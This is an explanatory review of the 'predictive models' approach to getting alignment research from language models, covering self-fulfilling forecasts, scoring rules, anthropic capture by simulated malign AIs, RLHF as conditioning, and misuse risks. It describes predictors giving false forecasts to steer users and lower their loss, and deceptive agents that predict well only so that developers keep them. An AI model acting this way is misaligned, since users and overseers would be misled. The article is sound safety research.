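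Other predictors in the imagined world are a bigger problem. Suppose a rival company's model tries to predict the first model's output, or is similar enough to produce the same one. Even if depositors never see the first model's forecast of 98 percent, they see the same number in the rival's forecast and rush to withdraw their money. The first model's output is again tied to the outcome, so predicting a run is again self-consistent. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should contain no powerful AIs. Such a world is less likely than one without malign AIs, so conditioning on it is riskier.

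Predicting only the past removes the prediction's direct influence on what it predicts, provided the model treats the requested date as past. But the model's predictions also take its own existence into account, so every history it generates may lead to its creation, possibly earlier than it actually happened. If that history contains similar models, their answers may match its own, which brings back the problem of the rival.

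### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. Log loss and squared error are both proper. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that proper rules can reward manipulation when forecasts do affect outcomes. Chan also constructed a class of rules for yes-or-no questions that avoids this problem in a setting with audits.

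Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result for two outcomes. If there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the probabilities, some scoring rule brings the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as one likes. However, the penalty for the same error then varies enormously with the true probability, so a model trained this way might predict poorly in parts of the range. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule gives this guarantee. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so the two-outcome result doesn't carry over to it.

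Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take in response. If the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, fixing the action removes the influence. But the predictor can now lower its expected loss by giving false forecasts that steer people away from some actions. In Hudson's example, a good outcome has a 50 percent chance under one action and a 25 percent chance under another. If the predictor reports both chances accurately, the user chooses the better action and the expected log loss is 0.69. If it instead gives the better action only a 20 percent chance, the user picks the worse one, the expected loss falls to 0.56, and nobody tests the false forecast because the user didn't take the better action.

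Hudson's remedy is to score two or more predictors by how much each beats the others. Steering the user to a more predictable action then gives no advantage, because it makes the task easier for all the predictors. The proof that this leads the user to choose their best action assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, ordinary training rewarded steering. Competition between predictors prevented steering and reduced it in models that had already learned it.

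*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that ordinary scoring rules fail in general, even when each action's outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. The paper gives two remedies. One bases the score on the user's utility, which requires knowing what the user wants and assuming that the user acts on the forecast. The other subtracts an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was. In the bank example, this would reduce the expected losses of 0.20 and 0.10 to zero, so the predictor would gain nothing from the run. But the paper's estimators need at least two observed outcomes for every action after the same forecast, and a forecast about 2050 can't supply them because the year will happen only once.

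Training can also avoid the incentive by holding the outcome probabilities fixed while it adjusts the forecast, then measuring them again. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeating this leads to self-consistent forecasts that aren't selected by score. If the first forecast of a run on the bank is 20 percent, the next is 5 percent and the forecast stays there. If the first is 60 percent, the forecast settles at 98 percent. This procedure removes the motive to cause a run but can still produce one, because the result depends on the first forecast.

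### Predictors blind to their own effects

Ideally, a predictor would never account for how its output affects the outcome, a property called consequence-blindness. Hubinger and colleagues find this property hard to define, because a prediction can have effects through its readers, through other AIs, through the questions people ask next, and through models that reason alike. They also don't know whether ordinary training would favor it.

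Bengio and colleagues put the requirement on the training process instead. They call training consequence-invariant if it uses a fixed dataset and developers never reward or select a model for the effects of its deployed predictions. Later events can enter only the data for a later training run. The predictor may still estimate the chance of a bank run for each forecast the newspaper might publish. Separate code then chooses among the self-consistent forecasts by written rules that people can audit. For example, a rule that prefers less predicted harm would choose the 5 percent forecast here.

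They prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those with similar loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. For example, if R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1 percent. The authors argue that both numbers are small, but the theorem doesn't give their values. It applies to a single predictor and to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. The authors leave interacting predictors to future work, so the problem of the rival company's model remains.

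Heitzig proposes having the predictor report a range, which removes the choice between self-consistent forecasts. In simple cases, the range runs from the probability without a forecast to the value that repeated forecasting reaches from there. For the bank, this is 5 to 20 percent, assuming people react to a range no more extremely than to the numbers within it. If the probability without a forecast were 60 percent, the range would be 60 to 98 percent, and publishing it could still cause the run. The method also requires estimating how people would react to every possible answer, which is feasible for a probability but hardly for a research paper.

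### A camera inside a simulation

Anthropic capture is named after anthropic reasoning (reasoning about which observer one might be), not the company Anthropic. Suppose a model predicts that a future malign AI will run 99 simulations that exactly reproduce the model's training data. If the model gives equal weight to the real source and each simulated one, it will assign a 99 percent probability to its data coming from a simulation. Its best prediction of the next page is then whatever the AI would choose to put there. This can happen even if the AI never exists, as long as the model predicts that it will.

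In the earlier cases of simulation risk, a malign AI wrote a page and a real camera recorded it. Here the AI controls the camera as well, so the predicted world can change in any way at any moment.

Hubinger and colleagues think no prompt can fix this. A prompt would help only if its contents were less likely in a simulation than in reality, and whoever runs a simulation can make anything happen in it. Unlikely prompts make the problem worse, because whoever runs a simulation might arrange an unlikely event, such as a random draw that leaves a forecast unread. Old training data doesn't help either, because a simulation can reproduce data from any year.

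They would therefore like the model to have one fixed, physical camera, such as whatever appears on certain websites from 2015 to 2022. Such a model can have uncertainty about how the scraper works, but its hypotheses include only physical processes in today's world, which excludes a simulated website. The alternative is a general inductor, which weights every process that could have produced its data by how well that process fits the data. Its hypotheses include simulations even if nobody put them there.

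Past data may not show which kind of model training has produced, since both kinds can predict it equally well. Keeping track of possible simulations uses capacity without improving the model's predictions in training, which favors the fixed camera. But a general search might be simpler to learn, because it doesn't need a built-in description of how the data was collected. For simulations to affect its predictions, a general inductor would also have to give simulators substantial weight. Jermyn's reply about the Solomonoff prior is that a language model gets its prior from its training data, which is a reason to doubt that it would.

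One proposal is to train a separate model of the camera under strong pressure to be fast, which might make a general search hard to learn. A model could also consider the simulations and refuse to be swayed by them, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail, but that would probably require something closer to an agent than a predictor. Being confident that the camera is fixed will probably require interpretability tools, which examine what a model computes internally.

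## Whether the method can compete with other uses of AI

Even a predictor with a fixed camera and a safe prompt would do little good if other ways of using AI were much cheaper or more capable, because most companies would choose those instead. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two requirements: implementation competitiveness, which means the model is no harder to build than its rivals, and performance competitiveness, which means it is about as useful once built.

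The authors were fairly hopeful about implementation. A company that wants an assistant starts by pre-training a language model, and in 2023 this step took the vast majority of the computation. If pre-training produces a predictor, the company already has one. Using it carefully takes extra work, since somebody has to write prompts that exclude AI authors. Interpretability tools would add more work, but the authors expected any safe use of a language model to need them.

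Performance is harder to secure. A predicted person can make long-term plans, so an agent isn't automatically better at planning. But a predictor uses some of its capacity to guess synonyms and formatting, which matter little for research, and an assistant that predicts a person will claim to be human. The authors think careful prompts can mostly fix these faults. They worry more about step-by-step work. Models solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, but a predicted researcher would divide a problem into parts that suit a person, which may not be the parts the model handles best. Asking for a researcher with the model's own unusual mix of strengths makes the model more likely to predict an AI. This problem has probably grown since 2023, because reinforcement learning lets a model learn by trial and error which steps work for it.

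### The human ceiling

The main restriction is that the predicted author has to be human. The human ceiling is the most that any conceivable group of people could achieve without AI, under perfect conditions and in a reasonable time (the authors suggest five years). If the requested text is above this ceiling, there is hardly any possible history in which people wrote it, so the predictor will almost certainly infer an AI author. The method therefore stops working above some level of capability. The authors hoped that the first models powerful enough to transform the world would still be below the ceiling, and that people could use them to align the next models.

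A predictive model could in principle produce better research than a model trained to imitate particular researchers, since there is no reason to expect an imitator to surpass the people it copies. If the prompt implies that a better researcher exists, the predictor could write what that person would write.

The authors also advise against asking for more than the model can deliver. A more ambitious request carries a higher simulation risk, which is unnecessary if the model would write an equally good paper for a modest one. They suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, measuring how the output improves down the list, and stopping where it no longer does. This improvement is difficult to measure in alignment research because experts often disagree about whether a new idea is good. Developers could calibrate on problems that people solved after the model's training data ended, but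 this doesn't work for problems that nobody has solved yet.

A simulated expert who is far more capable than anyone in the training data may also not reason as a person would. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, another early forum post, proposed simulating a world that contains a superhuman alignment researcher. A commenter objected that this context would be very new to the model, so its text might fail in ways that no human's would, and that equally sensible-looking prompts might produce radically different advice. The post's author replied that a model with a good enough understanding of the world would give similar answers to similar prompts, and that larger models already seemed less sensitive to phrasing.

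The commenter's objection seems strongest just below the ceiling, where the training data have the fewest examples. It applies even if the author isn't malign, because the paper could be wrong in an unfamiliar way that reviewers used to human mistakes might miss. Comparing the answers to several prompts would expose some of these errors, but not any that all the answers share.

### How well models predict events and papers

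In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues could cite only language models that forecast world events much worse than groups of human experts. That gap has nearly closed. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026, the accuracy of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them.

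A contest with current human forecasts gives a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest still scored higher than every individual bot.

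The 2050 request differs from these questions in three ways. It concerns a date more than 23 years away, while a seasonal tournament has to settle its questions within months. It is also conditional, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, though experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. Finally, it is about AI, where the best human and AI forecasters have repeatedly predicted slower progress than occurred. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would that year solve one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open problems in mathematics. In November, researchers used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which people had been trying to prove since 1859. AI may therefore already be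 past the human ceiling in parts of mathematics.

Predicting research papers is closer to what the method needs. In *PreScience*, Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models the titles and abstracts of the earlier work that most influenced a real AI paper, and had them write the new paper's title and abstract. A language model then scored the similarity from 1 to 10. As a baseline, one of the influential earlier papers, chosen at random, scored 4.31. GPT-5 scored 5.64, or 5.86 when it could also search the older literature. One prediction scored 9 because it anticipated that a direction in a model's activations would reveal whether a question was answerable. This is impressive, but the list of influences is a large hint that nobody could supply for a paper from 2050. The researchers also chained their models together to generate a year of artificial papers, which were less varied and less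 novel than the real ones. A predictor that has to fill in two decades of research before writing the requested page might diverge much further from real research.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested models on 4,760 scientific advances from 2024 to early 2026. For advances made after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 picked the right technical approach from four options 79 percent of the time. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen by a given date 49 percent of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57 percent of the time. Its predicted dates were on average 9.5 months too late.

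When the models had to propose a method themselves, GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the method the researchers actually used. This is less of a concern because the user of a predictor needs a solution that works, whether or not researchers would have found it. It is more worrying that the proposals became much more detailed between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, rising from 2.9 to 6.2, while their feasibility stayed about the same. Predicted papers could similarly become more convincing without becoming more correct.

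The method may also be less safe if the model predicts that human research will go slowly, because the model will then be more likely to attribute an early success to an AI.

A model can score well at forecasting research by making predictions too broad to be useful, such as "researchers will study oversight" for 2050. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models read a field's recent papers and propose five ideas, then checked whether papers from roughly the next four months matched any of them. With the same prompting method, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had at least one match 95 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the much stronger GPT-4.1. The small model's ideas were broader, which may explain part of its lead.

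These tests used models older than the best of late 2026, so they probably understate what a current model can do. They still suggest that a model good at forecasting elections and prices won't necessarily be good at writing a paper that doesn't exist yet.

### What fine-tuning does to a predictor

Most people use fine-tuned models, which have gone through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that the resulting model is still a predictor, but with a fixed condition such as "the following answer is helpful". If this is true, the safety methods for prompts also apply to fine-tuned models. Otherwise, training may have produced an agent that pursues high ratings or something else, and changing the condition won't make it safe.

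The main theoretical support comes from Tomasz Korbak and co-authors. Developers usually stop the model from moving too far from its original behavior by subtracting a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how much the new distribution of texts p differs from the original one p0. Training then maximizes the average reward r minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The optimum is

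p(x) ∝ p0(x) exp(r(x)/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) acts as the strength of the evidence for text x.

For example, suppose a model writes a vague essay (reward 0) 90 percent of the time and a concrete one (reward 1) 10 percent of the time. With β = 1, the concrete essay gets a weight of 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27 against 0.9 for the vague one, so its probability rises to about 23 percent. With β = 0.5 it rises to about 45 percent. With β = 0.1 it rises to more than 99.9 percent, so a weak penalty amounts to treating the reward as near-certain evidence.

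The formula also implies that training doesn't change the relative odds of two texts with the same reward, such as a human's paper and a malign AI's paper that raters can't tell apart. If the malign paper reads slightly better and earns a reward of 1.2 while the human's earns 1, then at β = 0.1 its odds relative to the human's paper grow by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and a 1 percent chance becomes about 7 percent. Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounding rewards to limit how far training can move the model from its original predictions.

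Real training only approximates this optimum. Fine-tuned models often converge on one way of earning a high reward and rarely use others that are equally good, which contradicts the rule about relative odds. Even if the hypothesis holds, the developer may not know which condition training has imposed, because "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" can earn the same reward.

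Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, so that talking to one of Anthropic's assistants is somewhat like talking to a character in a story. This account is close to the hypothesis and supports the view that fine-tuned models are still predictors of a kind. However, the 2023 method depends on predicting people, and the Assistant is an AI character.

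The hypothesis fits well with the paper's guess that fine-tuning draws on existing abilities and adds no entirely new ones. The formula supports this in a strict sense, because a text that the original model would never write still has zero probability after training. The distinction matters less in practice, because making existing abilities more reliable can give the user what is effectively a new one. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and the original model gets each step right 90 percent of the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 37 percent of the time.

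In a closely related example, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that compact models fine-tuned on pairs of research ideas with known results matched or beat leading general models at predicting which idea would do better. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers is also now standard in training models that reason at length. Both developments weaken the 2023 argument that the method is cheap to implement. A company still gets a predictor from pre-training, but it may give up considerable ability if it doesn't train the model further.

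### Prediction as a simple goal

Hubinger and colleagues also preferred predictors because training them may be less likely to produce a deceptive agent, one that predicts well during training only so that its developers keep it, and pursues some other goal when it can. They argue that in a model that already understands the world, it takes very little information to specify the goal of predicting the next token. Specifying the goal of satisfying human preferences takes much more, because the goal has to specify what counts as a preference and whose preferences count.

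Suppose, using invented figures, that training halves a goal's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. If the simplest long-term goal takes 20 bits and prediction takes 22, the deceptive agent is favored over the predictor by only 4 to 1, and a small change in training could reverse this. If satisfying human preferences takes 60 bits, the deceptive agent is favored over an agent with that goal by about a trillion to 1. Nobody can measure these lengths in a real model, so the argument supports a comparison between goals but not an estimate of how likely a predictor is to be safe.

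A fixed physical camera would rule out anthropic capture, but describing it takes extra bits, which makes the comparison less favorable to the predictive model. A deceptive agent needn't store a description of the camera, because it can work out what its developers expect. One proposal for narrowing this gap is to collect the data as simply as possible.

Pre-training has two further advantages. It gives a model little reason to learn about its own situation, which a deceptive agent must understand. It also rewards each prediction separately, so a model gains nothing directly from long-term plans. However, the model has to predict people who make such plans, so it probably learns how to plan anyway.

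Reinforcement learning could turn that machinery into the model's own way of choosing what to do. A model that only has to act as one helpful character no longer needs to predict everyone else, and training might keep the character's planning and discard the rest. A model trained this way also has to store the condition in its weights, whereas a prompted model can read it from the prompt. Storing a complicated condition could take more bits than storing a simple goal plus the ability to guess what earns a reward. Proposed remedies include mixing pre-training data into the later training, or using a KL penalty, so that the model remains a general predictor. These doubts become more pressing with more reinforcement learning, which has also made models more useful.

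### AI agents that do the research themselves

Laboratories in 2026 mostly give an AI agent a task and let it write code, run experiments and react to the results, rather than asking a model what a human researcher would have written. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an earlier internal test on difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Even so, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company considered its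 research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast.

Agents have a large advantage in experimental work because they can run an experiment and find out that an idea fails. A predicted paper may report an experiment in detail, but nobody has run it, and the numbers are only predictions of what such a paper would contain. Somebody has to run all the important experiments before anyone relies on the results. The difference is smaller for theoretical work, where readers can check the argument. Agents also aren't limited to what people could do.

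The success of other uses of AI also makes the human-only request less plausible. If AI already does a good part of the research in 2026, a 2050 in which people did all of it requires a sharp break with the present. A model with recent data will give that break a low probability, which raises the simulation risk.

The case for predictors rests on safety, which remains an open question for agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes Anthropic as saying that whether alignment can be solved if AI systems build their own successors is "something we are least certain about." The company fears that rare failures could compound from one generation to the next. A predictor whose abilities stay below the highest human level avoids some of this danger, but it would have to produce useful alignment research before agents made it obsolete.

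*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, another attempt to get research from a system without goals of its own. It would generate theories that explain the available data and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Hubinger's predictor estimates what somebody would write, so it can't tell a correct paper from a merely persuasive one. If Scientist AI worked, a user could ask whether an alignment method is sound instead of asking what a future author would write.

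Training a model to distinguish what is true from what people assert would avoid much of the simulation risk, but ordinary pre-training doesn't do this, so the method is probably harder to implement than Hubinger's. The more recent theorem by Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, but it doesn't show that a non-agentic system would do research as well as an agent.

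### The same model in less careful hands

A competitive predictor would also create a problem because other people would have one too and might use it less carefully. Hubinger and colleagues expect rival companies to copy whatever kind of model succeeds first, since inventing a different kind is expensive. But those companies might not copy the careful prompts, and trying a new prompt takes almost no effort. One team might spend months on a safe request for alignment research while another asked an equally good model for a design from a superintelligence.

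Carelessness inside the first team would be enough to produce a manipulative answer. In an example from the paper, an employee receives one after asking about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or after looking up stock prices for the year they plan to retire. If each such request carried an independent 0.1 percent risk of a manipulative answer, a thousand requests would have about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

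The authors conclude that whoever gets a powerful predictor first must use it quickly for something that makes everyone safer, such as a large advance in alignment or better coordination between companies. They count this among the approach's largest difficulties. They also want developers to filter out obviously unsafe prompts. A filter could easily catch a forum page dated 2050, but a question about share prices at retirement looks much like an ordinary request for financial advice.
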